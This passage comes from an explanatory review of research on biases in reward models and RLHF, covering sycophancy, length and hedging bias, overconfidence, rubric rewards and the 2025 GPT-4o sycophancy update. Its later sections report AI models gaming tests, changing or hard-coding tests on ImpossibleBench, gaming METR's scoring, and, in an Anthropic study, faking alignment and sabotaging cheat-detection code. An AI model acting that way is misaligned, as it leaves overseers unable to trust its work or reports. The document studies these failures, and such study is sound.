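Arithmetic nearly guarantees this result, because the same reward model defined the groups and selected the answers. But a different model wrote the new answers, so the test shows that a gap measured on answers written to specification can also hold for ordinary answers. There is less evidence on RLHF itself. A public model trained with PPO was more sycophantic than the SFT model it started from, but this compares only one pair of existing models.

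Shapira and colleagues also conjecture that the bias is stronger when the person who writes the prompt also judges the answers, because people who hold a mistaken belief may prefer answers that agree with it. They did not test this, but it could help explain why Chatbot Arena's voters favour agreement with invalid moral claims. Thumbs-up feedback in a chatbot also comes from the person who wrote the prompt.

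### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI updated the GPT-4o model in ChatGPT, which had about 500 million weekly users. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. By April 27, OpenAI could see that something was wrong. It changed the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before a conversation, and began withdrawing the update the next day.

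OpenAI first said, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), its fuller account, says the GPT‑4o update combined several changes, including fresher data, better use of memory and a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

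A modest change in weights can have this effect. Suppose the primary signal subtracts 0.2 points from an answer for agreeing with a false belief, while user feedback adds 0.4. If the primary signal has 80% of the weight, agreeing lowers the combined score by 0.08 points, but at 60%, it raises the score by 0.04. With β at 0.2, a model that started at 30% agreement would fall to 22% in the first case and rise to 34% in the second. These numbers are invented because OpenAI has not published its weights.

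OpenAI's checks before the release did not stop the update. Results on its standard tests generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model liked it. That trial measured thumbs-up ratings, among other things, so it could have the same bias as the new training signal. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and gave more weight to the users' reactions. It later promised to add such tests and to treat such problems as reasons to block a release.

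OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment. It published no experiment that removed only the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so the case suggests that user feedback contributed but doesn't show how much. The ratings came from OpenAI's own users, so its rivals could not have picked up the same bias by sharing a vendor. But another company that rewards its chatbot for pleasing users could produce a similar bias independently.

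### Correcting one bias can strengthen another

A lab that knows its reward favours agreement can subtract a penalty from agreeing answers. Shapira and colleagues derived the smallest penalty that stops RLHF from raising the rate of agreement:

penalty = β × ln(m₁/m₀), or zero if that is negative

In the worked example, the penalty equals the reward gap of 0.20 points, so the model stays at its starting 30%. To apply the penalty, a lab needs software that reliably detects agreement with a false belief. The researchers did not test the penalty in training.

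*Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) argues that correcting one bias in a reward model can lead training to exploit another. Reward models usually have several biases, and if a penalty stops one from raising the reward, the others still can. To demonstrate this, the researchers trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small Meta model, with GRPO and one of Skywork's public reward models. They subtracted 0, 4 or 8 points from the reward for every 100 tokens in an answer and ran each setting four times.

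| Measure | Before training | No penalty | 4 points per 100 tokens | 8 points per 100 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average answer length, in tokens | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| Accuracy on multiple-choice questions (MMLU) | 60% | 61% | 61% | 62% |
| Accuracy on open-ended questions (TriviaQA) | 56% | 56% | 52% | 41% |
| Average stated confidence | 81% | 80% | 82% | 84% |
| Correct answers abandoned when the user objects | 65% | 58% | 65% | 60% |

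The penalty shortened answers as intended, but at its highest setting, the model was also less accurate on open-ended questions and more confident in its answers. RLHF without the penalty had neither effect, so the penalty caused both changes. A developer who checked only length and multiple-choice accuracy would have concluded that the penalty worked.

The gap between the model's stated confidence and its accuracy grew from 24 percentage points without the penalty to 43 with the strongest penalty. Accuracy fell by 15 points and stated confidence rose by 4, so the model became more overconfident mainly because it was wrong more often.

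Lamparth and colleagues suspect that hedging links length and confidence. Reward models tend to score confident answers higher, and caveats make answers longer. Under the strongest penalty, a ten-token caveat lowers the score by 0.8 points, in addition to whatever the reward model deducts for doubt. They did not directly test whether the model had learned to exploit the reward for confidence. They also used only one model, one reward model and one dataset, and the 95% interval for accuracy under the strongest penalty is wide, from 29% to 52%.

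A length penalty might also encourage agreement, because siding with a user can take fewer words than explaining why they are wrong. The researchers analysed 14,375 replies from eight models to people whom Reddit users had judged at fault in a dispute. Replies that endorsed the person's behaviour were about 125 characters shorter. However, the penalty did not significantly change sycophancy in the GRPO experiment, perhaps because the model already gave in so often.

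### Why standard tests can miss the change

Developers often test a corrected reward model on a fixed set of answers. Training then changes which answers the model writes, and the correction may work differently on those. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no fixed test set can solve this problem in general. They construct four starting models for which the reward, the correction and every possible score on the test set are the same. After training, the four outcomes differ:

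- Quality improves, and no other bias changes.
- Quality improves, but another bias changes too.
- Quality fails to improve, and another bias changes.
- Quality falls without a change in any other bias, for example because the correction removed useful detail.

To tell these cases apart, a developer has to measure the quality of the trained model's own answers and check them for each bias of concern. Knowing the true quality of every answer in the test set would not be enough.

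A correction for length bias can appear to work when tested across all prompts, yet fail to reduce the bias among answers to the same prompt. One published correction estimates how reward rises with length across all prompts and subtracts that trend. In tests on five reward models, this cut the average strength of the correlation between reward and length across prompts from 0.32 to 0.04. But best-of-N selection and GRPO compare answers to the same prompt, and among those answers the average strength of the correlation rose slightly, from 0.10 to 0.12. Three of the reward models switched from favouring long answers to favouring short ones.

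Lamparth and colleagues also reviewed 30 published corrections. Answer quality fell in at least one setting for five of them, including two where it fell only in the researchers' own tests. Another twelve reported better answers after training or selection but did not track enough other biases. The remaining thirteen did not isolate or measure the effect on answer quality. None reported enough to show that it had removed a bias rather than replaced it, and none measured the trained model's confidence. This standard is demanding, and a correction that does not meet it may still have worked.

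### If many labs apply the same correction

Several developers already use length penalties. NVIDIA added one to the RLHF stage of *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) and reported that verbosity fell by 30% with no loss of accuracy. Xiaomi describes another in *MiMo-V2.6* (2026). Both penalties are based on an answer's length relative to other answers to the same prompt, so hard questions can still get long answers. Both are also designed to encourage brevity only in good answers. Lamparth and colleagues penalized every token in every answer, which may be more harmful.

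Other results suggest that the design of the penalty matters. *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026) scaled down the rewards of long answers instead of subtracting points, and reported shorter answers without a loss of capability. NVIDIA alternately tightened and loosened the length controls for *Nemotron 3.5 Bolt E4B 4GB* (2026), and found that this helped accuracy while keeping answers short. But steady accuracy on the chosen tests doesn't rule out bias substitution, since multiple-choice accuracy also held steady in the GRPO experiment.

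Long answers can also be a symptom of another problem. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), training with rubric rewards made answers to medical questions less appropriate, and making the answers 42% shorter did not help. Adding a KL penalty restored their appropriateness only by preventing the model from learning much. Judging the criteria together worked better than adding up points for each one. If all labs used a length penalty to address a problem like this, it would shorten their models' answers without fixing the problem.

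Suppose ten labs have reward models that favour both long and confident answers. If each lab adds the same length penalty, all ten models could become less verbose but more overconfident, which users find harder to notice. Confidence is likely to replace length because several unrelated groups of raters dislike hedging. Each lab would see shorter answers and might conclude that the correction had worked.

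The same penalty could also make the labs' models less alike. The proof with four starting models means that a correction can succeed at one lab and fail at another, even if both use the same reward model. A shared correction is most likely to create a new shared bias when the labs' reward models share a second bias and their starting models often write answers that exploit it. Lamparth and colleagues trained only one starting model, so their experiment can't show how often this happens. They recommend testing each correction on at least two starting models from different families and tracking length, confidence and sycophancy in the trained models' answers.

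## Does the same preference data give different reward models the same biases?

Developers usually build a reward model from an existing language model, often one that has already been through post-training, such as Meta's Llama 3.2 Instruct. Two labs could therefore use identical preference data but start from different models. If their reward models still end up with the same biases, the data is the likely cause. If the biases differ, the reward models have kept some of the differences between their starting models.

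### "Love" and "Freedom"

*Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) examined ten leading open reward models, six built on Llama 3 models and four on Google's Gemma 2. In earlier work, Christian had noticed that two reward models from the same developer, trained on the same preference data, gave their top scores to different answers about the greatest thing ever. The one built on Gemma scored variations of "Love" highest, while the one built on Llama scored variations of "Freedom" highest.

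To measure this, the researchers used a dictionary from psychology that sorts words into agency (individual goals, such as "success" and "skills") and communion (relationships, such as "love" and "friends"). Each reward model scored 263 of these words as answers to 54 versions of the question, half about the best thing and half about the worst. For the best thing, the Llama group ranked agency words higher than the Gemma group did, and communion words lower. The pattern reversed for the worst thing, so the models weren't just scoring certain words higher regardless of the question.

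The differences were between 0.40 and 0.43 standard deviations, a medium effect. If the ranks followed a bell curve, a randomly chosen value from the higher group would exceed one from the lower group about 61% of the time. The Llama group's preference for agency is also only relative to the Gemma group. Across the whole vocabulary, the ten highest-scoring tokens in the Gemma group included, on average, five communion words and no agency words, while those in the Llama group included 3.7 communion words and 2.3 agency words.

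A second dictionary, of moral terms, gave less clear results. When the question was about the best thing, the Llama group ranked words about authority and fairness higher, and the Gemma group ranked words about care, loyalty and sanctity higher. Only the difference for care words clearly reversed when the question was about the worst thing. For authority, loyalty and sanctity, the same group ranked the words higher on both questions, which looks more like familiarity with the words than a moral preference.

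Christian and colleagues then found the agency and communion split in the probabilities of the language models themselves, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B. It appeared in both the base and post-trained versions, so Google's and Meta's post-training can't be the whole explanation.

They also worked out what reward would turn Gemma into Llama, starting from the same implied reward that DPO uses. Its log ratio is largest for junk that neither model would ever write, so they weighted it:

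½(p + q) × (log q − log p)

Here p is Gemma's probability for a token and q is Llama's. If a word has a 10% chance in Gemma and a 60% chance in Llama, its score is 0.63. A stray symbol with a one-in-a-trillion chance in Gemma and a one-in-a-billion chance in Llama has a much larger log ratio, 6.9, but its weighted score is almost zero. Among the roughly 85,500 tokens that both models use, "Freedom" had the highest score and "Love" had nearly the lowest, with only a formatting mark below it. "Freedom" also scored above "Love" in all 21 pairings of a Llama 3 model with a Gemma 2 model, and the gap generally grew with model size, up to 70 billion parameters for Llama, so the difference is not limited to small models.

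### How much preference data shrinks the gap

Public reward models differ in more than their starting points, so Christian and colleagues trained their own from Llama 3.2 3B Instruct and the post-trained Gemma 2 2B, with the same data and settings for both. On the 77,000 pairs of Skywork's cleaned public collection, the gap between the two reward models was widest at the first checkpoint, narrowed over roughly the first 4,000 of 9,600 steps, and then stayed about the same. Both models had moved towards each other. The one built on Gemma raised its scores for words like "choice" and lowered them for "neighbors", while the one built on Llama raised "families" and lowered "accuracy".

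The researchers repeated the training with 13,000 to 106,000 preference pairs from Unified Feedback, a collection that doesn't overlap with Skywork's. The source of the data made little difference, but the amount mattered. It took roughly 100,000 pairs to largely offset the starting model's influence. A big lab can afford to collect that many, as Meta did for Llama 2.

Two results suggest that 100,000 pairs are not always enough to close the gap. A reward model built on Alibaba's Qwen2.5-3B favoured communion even more than the one built on Gemma, and it still differed from the other two after 106,000 pairs. Public Llama and Gemma reward models called GRMs also differed markedly after more than 630,000 pairs. However, the GRM method deliberately preserves the starting model's ability to write text, and may preserve its preferences too.

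These results all concern one-word answers, and the researchers tracked the training runs with a single question. Nobody has shown that a reward model's preference for "Freedom" affects how a chatbot handles a mistaken user. But the experiment does show that two reward models trained on identical data can end up with different preferences.

### Familiar text and borrowed reward models

Reward models also tend to favour text from the model they were built on. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) compared how reward models built on Tülu, Llama and Qwen models ranked answers from eight language models to 977 prompts. Each group ranked its own family's answers slightly higher than the other groups did. The comparison is between reward models because some of the eight language models may write better answers, which would affect every reward model's ranking.

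The training data had a separate effect. Reward models trained on Tülu 3's preference data, which includes answers from a Tülu model, ranked Tülu's answers higher than reward models trained on Skywork's data did. With either dataset, reward models still leaned towards the family of the model they started from.

Malik and colleagues also trained reward models on different combinations of starting model and dataset, and measured how often each reward model picked the one good answer out of four. The table shows some of the results for the best reward model from each combination.

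| Starting model | Preference data | Avoiding factual errors | Avoiding off-topic answers | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Tülu 3 | 75% | 76% | 64% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Skywork | 63% | 92% | 67% |
| Tülu 3 8B SFT | Tülu 3 | 74% | 71% | 62% |
| Tülu 3 8B SFT | Skywork | 63% | 94% | 61% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct | Tülu 3 | 69% | 76% | 65% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct | Skywork | 61% | 83% | 72% |

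Switching from Tülu's data to Skywork's made all three reward models worse at avoiding factual errors, by 9 to 13 points. Changing the starting model changed the score by at most 6 points. The starting model mattered more in mathematics, at least with Skywork's data, where Qwen finished 11 points ahead of Tülu. These are skills rather than biases, but the first result means that two labs that both relied on Skywork's data would probably both reward more factual errors, whatever models they started from.

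A lab could avoid the starting-model problem by using a rival's finished reward model, but this seems to work badly. Ai2 used PPO with 17 reward models to train Tülu 3 8B SFT, which averaged 54.1 on nine tests beforehand. Nine decent reward models built on Tülu models, with matching training prompts, raised the average to about 60. Three built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct had scored higher on the reward model benchmark but raised the average only to between 54.5 and 56.4. Malik and colleagues advise developers to copy a good reward model's recipe instead of using the model itself. A lab that does this trains a reward model from its own language model, which brings back whatever preferences that language model had.

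### Every reward model penalised hedging

*One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested biases that users are more likely to notice. Three of its five reward models came from Skywork's second series, which used the same training pipeline on different starting models. The fourth, from Ai2, was trained on different data but built on Llama 3.1 8B, like one of the Skywork models. The fifth, an older model from the OpenAssistant project, was built on DeBERTa, a small language model.

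| Reward model | Accuracy lost when the right answer hedges | Right answer chosen when concise | Right answer chosen when padded | Sides with a user's wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork, on Llama 3.1 8B | 27 points | 75% | 68% | 31% |
| Skywork, on Qwen3 8B | 23 points | 85% | 71% | 24% |
| Skywork, on Qwen3 0.6B | 31 points | 79% | 68% | 43% |
| Ai2, on Llama 3.1 8B | 23 points | 81% | 56% | 58% |
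| OpenAssistant, on DeBERTa | 9 points | 50% | 84% | 63% |

For the hedging test, the researchers took questions from four benchmarks and began some answers with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think". A reward model should score a wrong answer higher with the hedge than without it. Overall, all five models did the opposite, and the only exception among the 20 combinations of model and benchmark was Ai2's model on a trivia set called PlausibleQA. When only the right answer was hedged, accuracy fell by 22.6 percentage points on average.

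On the mathematics questions, the four newer reward models chose the direct version of the right answer at least 99% of the time, whether or not they could identify it as right. Preferring a direct answer is reasonable when it is right, but the penalty for less direct answers evidently didn't depend on the models' uncertainty.

Neither a different starting model nor different data removed the penalty. That fits the rater studies, in which several unrelated groups disliked hedging. But the test used one stock phrase in front of short answers, so a reward model might penalize a specific, well-explained caveat less.

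### Length bias can reverse

The length test used school mathematics problems. Each reward model compared a wrong answer of about 184 words with a right answer that was either about 171 words long or padded to about 477. OpenAssistant's model was choosing by length. It did no better than guessing when the lengths were similar, but chose the padded right answer 84% of the time. Padding had the opposite effect on the four newer models, lowering their accuracy by between 8 and 25 points.

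Fein and colleagues attribute the reversal to developers who overcorrected when they curated their data to remove the preference for long answers. This is plausible, but they did not test it by training a reward model with and without the curation. Marking down an answer for being almost three times as long as necessary is defensible, but it becomes a problem when a wrong answer wins as a result.

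The newer models don't always score longer answers lower. On the varied questions in RewardBench 2, all four still tended to score them higher, with correlations of 0.27 to 0.47, compared with 0.61 for OpenAssistant's model. The longer answers there may also be better. Among answers to the same everyday prompt, the correlations were weak, slightly positive for the three Skywork models and slightly negative for Ai2's. A lab could therefore fix the bias in one kind of conversation and create the opposite bias in another.

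### Sycophancy and style

To test sycophancy, Fein and colleagues kept only the questions that a reward model could answer correctly alone, then had the user suggest a wrong answer. The reward models favored the user's wrong answer between 24% and 63% of the time.

Sycophancy seems to depend more on the preference data and training method than on the starting model. The Ai2 and Skywork models built on Llama 3.1 8B have similar starting points but different training. Ai2's model sided with the user 58% of the time and Skywork's 31%, and Ai2's was more sycophantic on all four benchmarks. The two larger Skywork models have the same training but different starting points. They sided with the user 31% and 24% of the time, and which one was more sycophantic varied by benchmark. This conclusion rests on only three reward models, and size probably matters too, since the smallest Skywork model sided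 with the user 43% of the time.

The evidence on writing style is less clear. The researchers took 4,800 answers, measured how typical each was of one language model compared with nine others, and checked whether typical answers earned more reward. The correlations averaged only about 0.1. Reward models also did not always give the highest rewards to the style of the model they were built on. For Skywork's reward model built on Qwen3 8B, the correlation was 0.06 for Qwen3 8B's style, compared with 0.17 for Llama 3.1 8B's and 0.24 for Qwen2.5 7B's.

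All five reward models favoured the style of Qwen2.5 7B most, with correlations from 0.18 to 0.37. The test did not control for quality, so answers in that style may have been better. But if the preference is purely stylistic, it would push models from different labs towards the same way of writing. That would work against the preference for familiar text that Malik and colleagues found.

### Reward models compared with people

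A reward model can share its raters' biases or add its own. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) tested this with four reward models, two built on Gemma 2 and two on Llama 3, all trained on Skywork's public preference data. For each of five features, they had GPT-4o rewrite an answer to add the feature, then rewrite the result to remove it. They compared the two rewrites so that any traces of GPT-4o's editing would appear in both. Three people judged each of 100 pairs per feature.

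The reward models chose the longer answer 60% of the time, compared with 34% for people, and the answer with more jargon 48% of the time, compared with 21%. They also chose vague answers much more often than people did. Their strongest preference was for lists and other visible structure, which they chose almost 90% of the time, but people chose these about as often.

With flattery, by contrast, the reward models chose the more flattering answer no more often than people did, which was about half the time. Three AI judges, GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro, chose it roughly 75% to 85% of the time. This test measured a validating tone, whereas Fein and colleagues measured acceptance of a wrong answer, so the results don't conflict. A lab that replaced a reward model like these with an AI judge could make its chatbot more flattering, even if it meant to avoid human biases.

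Bharadwaj and colleagues looked for the source of these preferences in 2,500 of the training pairs. When only one answer was a list, it was the preferred answer 65.5% of the time. When only one contained jargon, it was preferred 54.4% of the time. The models could therefore have learned to favour lists and jargon from the data. The data explain the preference for long and vague answers less well. Length and vagueness were related to the preferred answer in much the same way as in the new human judgments, yet the reward models favoured them far more than people did.

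The researchers treat the labels in this data as human preferences, but AI models supplied most of them. Some of the gap between reward models and people may therefore be a gap between AI labels and people. The researchers also mostly report averages across the four reward models, so the published results can't show whether those built on Gemma differed from those built on Llama.

### Which biases a correction removed

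Fein and colleagues tried to remove biases without retraining. A reward model turns each prompt and answer into a long list of numbers, h, and calculates the score from it. The researchers averaged these lists over hedged answers and over direct ones. The difference between the two averages is a direction, p, which they scaled to length one and subtracted from every answer:

h − (p · h) p

If direct answers lie two units further along this direction than hedged ones, and each unit adds half a point to the score, directness adds one point. The subtraction reduces that to zero.

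This nearly eliminated the average hedging penalty in every model. It also raised the accuracy of Ai2's model on padded answers from 56% to 76% and, in some models, reduced a bias towards answers in certain positions in a list. Average accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell by less than one point.

The same method failed for sycophancy, because the reward model represents agreeing with a user who is right in much the same way as agreeing with one who is wrong. On one benchmark, the correction only reduced how often Ai2's model accepted wrong suggestions from 55% to 52%. On questions the model had first answered wrongly by itself, its acceptance of correct suggestions fell from 78% to 20%. The researchers expect style to be hard to correct this way too, since no single direction captured it well.

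Bharadwaj and colleagues retrained their reward models with up to 1,000 extra pairs per feature, most of them built so that the rejected answer had the unwanted feature. The models' preference for longer answers fell from 60% to 45%. Their disagreement with people fell by 17 points for jargon and 23 for vagueness, but the changes for length, structure and flattery were too small to distinguish from zero. The models had shown no unusual preference for flattery before retraining, so there was little to correct.

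### Data, starting model or neither

Of these biases, sycophancy towards mistaken users most plausibly comes from the preference data and how a lab trains on it. A preference for lists and jargon may also come from the data. The preference for agency or communion comes from the starting model, at least until there is a lot of preference data. Part of the preference for familiar text also comes from the starting model. Length bias changed direction in some tests after developers targeted it, so two labs with the same raw data could end up with opposite length biases.

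The penalty for hedging appeared with every starting model and every dataset, so neither explanation fits it. Changing the starting model would probably not remove the penalty, but a deliberate correction might.

The evidence comes from open reward models, most with 8 billion parameters or fewer. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google can train larger ones on far more comparisons. This might weaken the starting model's influence but make the reward model learn its raters' habits more thoroughly. The experiments measured biases in the reward models' scores, and none trained a chatbot on those scores to see which biases carried over.

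## Do automatic checks remove shared biases or bring new ones?

A unit test passes or fails a program regardless of how politely the model presents it, and a proof checker accepts a valid proof regardless of how sure the model sounds. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives this as the main advantage of verifiable rewards. A deterministic check has no reward-model error, so a model can cheat only by finding incorrect answers that pass. If labs replaced reward models with such checks, their raters' tastes and any biases those raters share would have less influence.

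But automatic checks don't necessarily remove sycophancy that a model has already learned. According to a theorem by Shapira and colleagues, training changes how often a model agrees with users only if agreeing answers tend to earn higher or lower rewards than other answers. Most maths problems contain no opinion to agree with, so checking the answers leaves the model as sycophantic as it was before. The check would reduce sycophancy only if some prompts included a user's mistaken opinion, because agreeing would then produce a wrong answer.

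Labs also combine automatic checks with other rewards. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) describes rule-based checkers for logic, code and instruction following, and a reward model for requests with no checkable answer. Its developers also gave zero reward to answers with overconfident claims or invented citations, presumably because their other rewards didn't discourage these enough.

### Sycophancy before and after

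In *How LLM Task-Adaptation Reshapes Alignment*, Elcock, Shen and colleagues (2026) used GRPO with automatic checks to further train four small, already post-trained Qwen and Llama models on maths or programming problems. They measured 15 kinds of behaviour before and after, including sycophancy. The measures moved by an average of 1.5 percentage points, compared with 5.0 after SFT on the same kinds of problem. Only three of the 60 model-measure combinations clearly shifted, and none of them involved sycophancy. The runs lasted at most 200 steps and had a KL penalty, so longer training might change more.

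Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, ran three sycophancy tests on open models saved after each training stage. Two of the models, Ai2's Tülu 3 8B and Olmo 3 7B, had RLVR as their final training stage. The table compares their scores just before and after it.

| Sycophantic behaviour | Tülu 3 before | Tülu 3 after | Olmo 3 before | Olmo 3 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
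| Gives up a right answer when the user objects | 45.1% | 45.7% | 63.8% | 67.9% |
| Sides with the user's stated opinion | 92.0% | 93.5% | 81.8% | 93.5% |
| Validates or spares the user when giving advice | 73.7% | 74.0% | 87.9% | 86.8% |

RLVR barely changed Tülu 3, which fits the results from Elcock and colleagues. But Olmo 3's agreement with opinions rose by 11.7 points during its RLVR stage, more than in any other training stage. Automatic checks may not be the cause, because *Olmo 3* (2025) lists over 31,000 general-chat prompts in that stage, alongside maths and code. Nobody has trained Olmo 3 without the chat prompts to test this.

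Tests that count changed answers can also mislead. In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) point out that a model switches to the user's answer only if the user's claim shifts it by more than the lead its own answer started with. They measure this lead as the log of the probability of the model's answer divided by the probability of the user's. A model that gives its own answer a 60% chance and the user's 20% has a lead of 1.1 (ln 3), so a shift of 1.5 changes its answer. If the chances are 90% and 5%, the lead is 2.9 and the same shift doesn't change the answer. The second model looks less sycophantic, although the user influenced both equally. Any training that makes a model more confident in its answers can therefore lower its sycophancy score on such a test without making users influence it less.

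An automatic reward can reduce sycophancy if a developer designs it to. *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (2026) did this without raters by using the Bayesian Truth Serum, a scoring rule from survey research that favours answers that turn out to be more common than predicted. On one dataset, sycophancy fell from 23% to 4%, and accuracy when the user's statement was present rose from 80% to 93%. It is unclear why this worked, since rewarding only the model's predictions about other answers did nearly as well.

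### Overconfidence without raters

Human raters dislike hedging, which can make models overconfident, but a reward based only on whether answers are right can have the same effect. If a right answer earns 1 point and anything else earns 0, a model with a 10% chance of guessing correctly averages 0.1 points by guessing and 0 by saying "I don't know." It therefore scores best by always guessing, and sounding certain doesn't lower its score.

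Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, trained Qwen3-8B with GRPO on maths problems. The model's average confidence on the AIME 2024 competition rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98. Its overconfidence, measured as the gap between confidence and accuracy wherever confidence is too high, grew from 0.312 to 0.362. They also prove that a model can earn the maximum reward by putting all its probability on a single correct answer, unless something else in the objective preserves variety. The reward gives the model no incentive to stay unsure about problems it gets wrong.

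A developer can instead score the stated confidence. One common penalty is the squared difference between the confidence and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If a model is right 60% of the time and always claims 95% confidence, its average penalty is 0.36. Always claiming 60% lowers the average to 0.24, the minimum for any fixed confidence. Two earlier methods that built calibration into the main objective left Qwen3-8B better calibrated than plain GRPO did, but less accurate. Ma and colleagues rewarded the reasoning and the confidence statement separately. Their method matched GRPO's accuracy and left a calibration error of 0.128, compared with 0.435 for the original model. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) also states that calibration doesn't emerge from a correctness reward and that developers have to train for it.

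*The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Tu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) gives more mixed evidence. Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct left 2,492 factual questions unanswered. A reasoning model trained with reinforcement learning left only 63, but was no more accurate on the questions both had tried. A Qwen model trained only to imitate DeepSeek-R1's answers left 76, so a model can learn to answer almost always through distillation, even if its lab never uses a verifiable reward. DeepSeek-R1 itself left fewer questions unanswered than DeepSeek-V3 (81 compared with 480), yet it was better calibrated. R1 also had preference training, so its calibration can't be credited to the automatic checks alone.

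### Passing the tests without doing the task

A program can pass its tests without doing what the user asked, for example if the model hard-codes the expected results or changes the tests. In 2025, Ziqian Zhong, Aditi Raghunathan and Nicholas Carlini measured this with ImpossibleBench, a set of coding tasks whose tests contradict the written instructions, so a model can pass only by breaking the instructions. GPT-5 passed 76% of the tasks in one version of the benchmark, and models from Anthropic and Alibaba also cheated. More capable models generally cheated more often.

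How often a model cheats depends heavily on the task. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, reported in June 2025 that OpenAI's o3 gamed the scoring in about 30% of its runs on a set of AI research tasks, but in under 1% on a larger set of software tasks. In the research tasks, o3 could see the code that scored it. So whether two labs' models learn to cheat may depend on how well each lab hides and protects its graders. If both labs buy the same faulty training environment from a vendor, their models could learn the same shortcut.

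In November 2025, Anthropic published a study of what else a model learns when it learns to cheat. The researchers told a pretrained model about ways to game tests, through extra training documents or in the prompt. They then trained it with reinforcement learning on coding environments that Anthropic had used for its own models and knew to be vulnerable to cheating. The model learned to cheat, as expected, and at about the same time began doing things nobody had rewarded, such as cooperating with malicious users and pretending to share its developer's goals. When asked to work on code for detecting this kind of cheating, it tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time.

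After ordinary RLHF on chat prompts, this model behaved well in conversation but still misbehaved in some agentic tasks, so a lab that tested it only in conversation would have missed the problem. One remedy was to tell the model during training that gaming the tests was acceptable. It still cheated, but the wider misbehaviour mostly disappeared. The researchers suggest that the model had previously linked cheating with being a bad actor, and stopped doing so once it was told that cheating was allowed.

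The experiment shows that one flaw in a grader can cause faults unrelated to code. It doesn't show how often this happens in normal training, because the researchers taught the model how to cheat and chose environments where cheating worked.

### How a rubric becomes a reward

No test can grade medical advice or a client memo, so labs use rubric rewards for such tasks. Someone writes a list of criteria and gives each a weight, and an AI judge decides whether an answer meets them. The reward is

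(total weight of the criteria met) / (total weight of all the criteria)

The criteria can come from experts. In *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (Bansal, Amer and colleagues, 2026), researchers at the investment company Vanguard had specialists grade about 100 rewritten search queries and explain their grades. The researchers turned the explanations into four weighted criteria, then checked the AI judge's scores against grades from the specialists. In this way, a few people's judgment can shape a very large number of rewards.

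AI models can also write the criteria. *Rethinking Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* (Hong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses one model both to write each rubric and to apply it. In the paper's example, a student model has to show that an equation has no solution because one side is always odd. The rubric has five criteria worth 22 points in total. One answer earned 17 points (77%) for giving a final result, factorising correctly, reasoning coherently and inventing no numbers. A fabricated answer earned 5 points (23%) just for stating a result. A judge that gave each answer a single overall score rated them 0.70 and 0.55, a much smaller gap.

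The rubric ranked these answers correctly, but the better one missed the odd-and-even argument, which is the point of the problem. It lost only 5 of 22 points for this, because a weighted sum lets a model make up for a serious omission with easier points.

### Why rubrics favour long answers

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) sorted 12,956 criteria from a public rubric collection by what the judge had to check. Criteria that reward an answer for containing something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a heading, had 90.2% of the weight, while those that require a claim to be true or something to be absent had 8.6%. Listing what a good answer should mention is much easier than listing every way it could be bloated or subtly false. The imbalance was smaller in HealthBench, a medical test with criteria written by physicians, where the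 shares were 76.1% and 22.5%.

The researchers, who work at the vendor Scale AI, trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical questions using such rubrics and an accurate AI judge. Three stronger judges then compared the trained model's answers with the original's. They preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when they had the rubrics, but preferred the original on 78.4% when they didn't. On a seven-point scale, completeness improved by 1.07 points, while factual correctness fell by 0.85 and conciseness by 2.91. The judge used in training had mostly applied the rubric correctly, so a better judge would not have solved the problem.

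*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* found a similar split in Qwen3-4B. The model's rubric coverage rose from 26.6 to 32.1, but its score on separate criteria for appropriate medical advice fell from 54.1 to 26.0, and its answers became four times as long. Told "My baby has a fever," it wrote almost 11,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria. The incentive was visible before training, when adding the name of a relevant item to an answer raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the most important advice lowered it by only 0.9.

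Two changes to the reward helped. The same paper grouped related criteria, so that an answer earned points only if it met every criterion in a group and avoided a stated failure. Appropriateness recovered to 36.8, still well below the untrained model. *Eat Your Precision* (2026) added a reward for leaving out unnecessary or false material. A model trained this way beat the original in 68.0% of comparisons on one medical test, compared with 10.6% for a model trained with the usual rubric reward.

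Any lab that uses checklists of desirable content could get this bias towards long answers, even with its own experts and AI judge. But the harm appears to vary by task. In creative writing, and to a lesser extent in dialogue, judges without a rubric preferred the models trained with ordinary rubric rewards.

### How accurate does a checker need to be?

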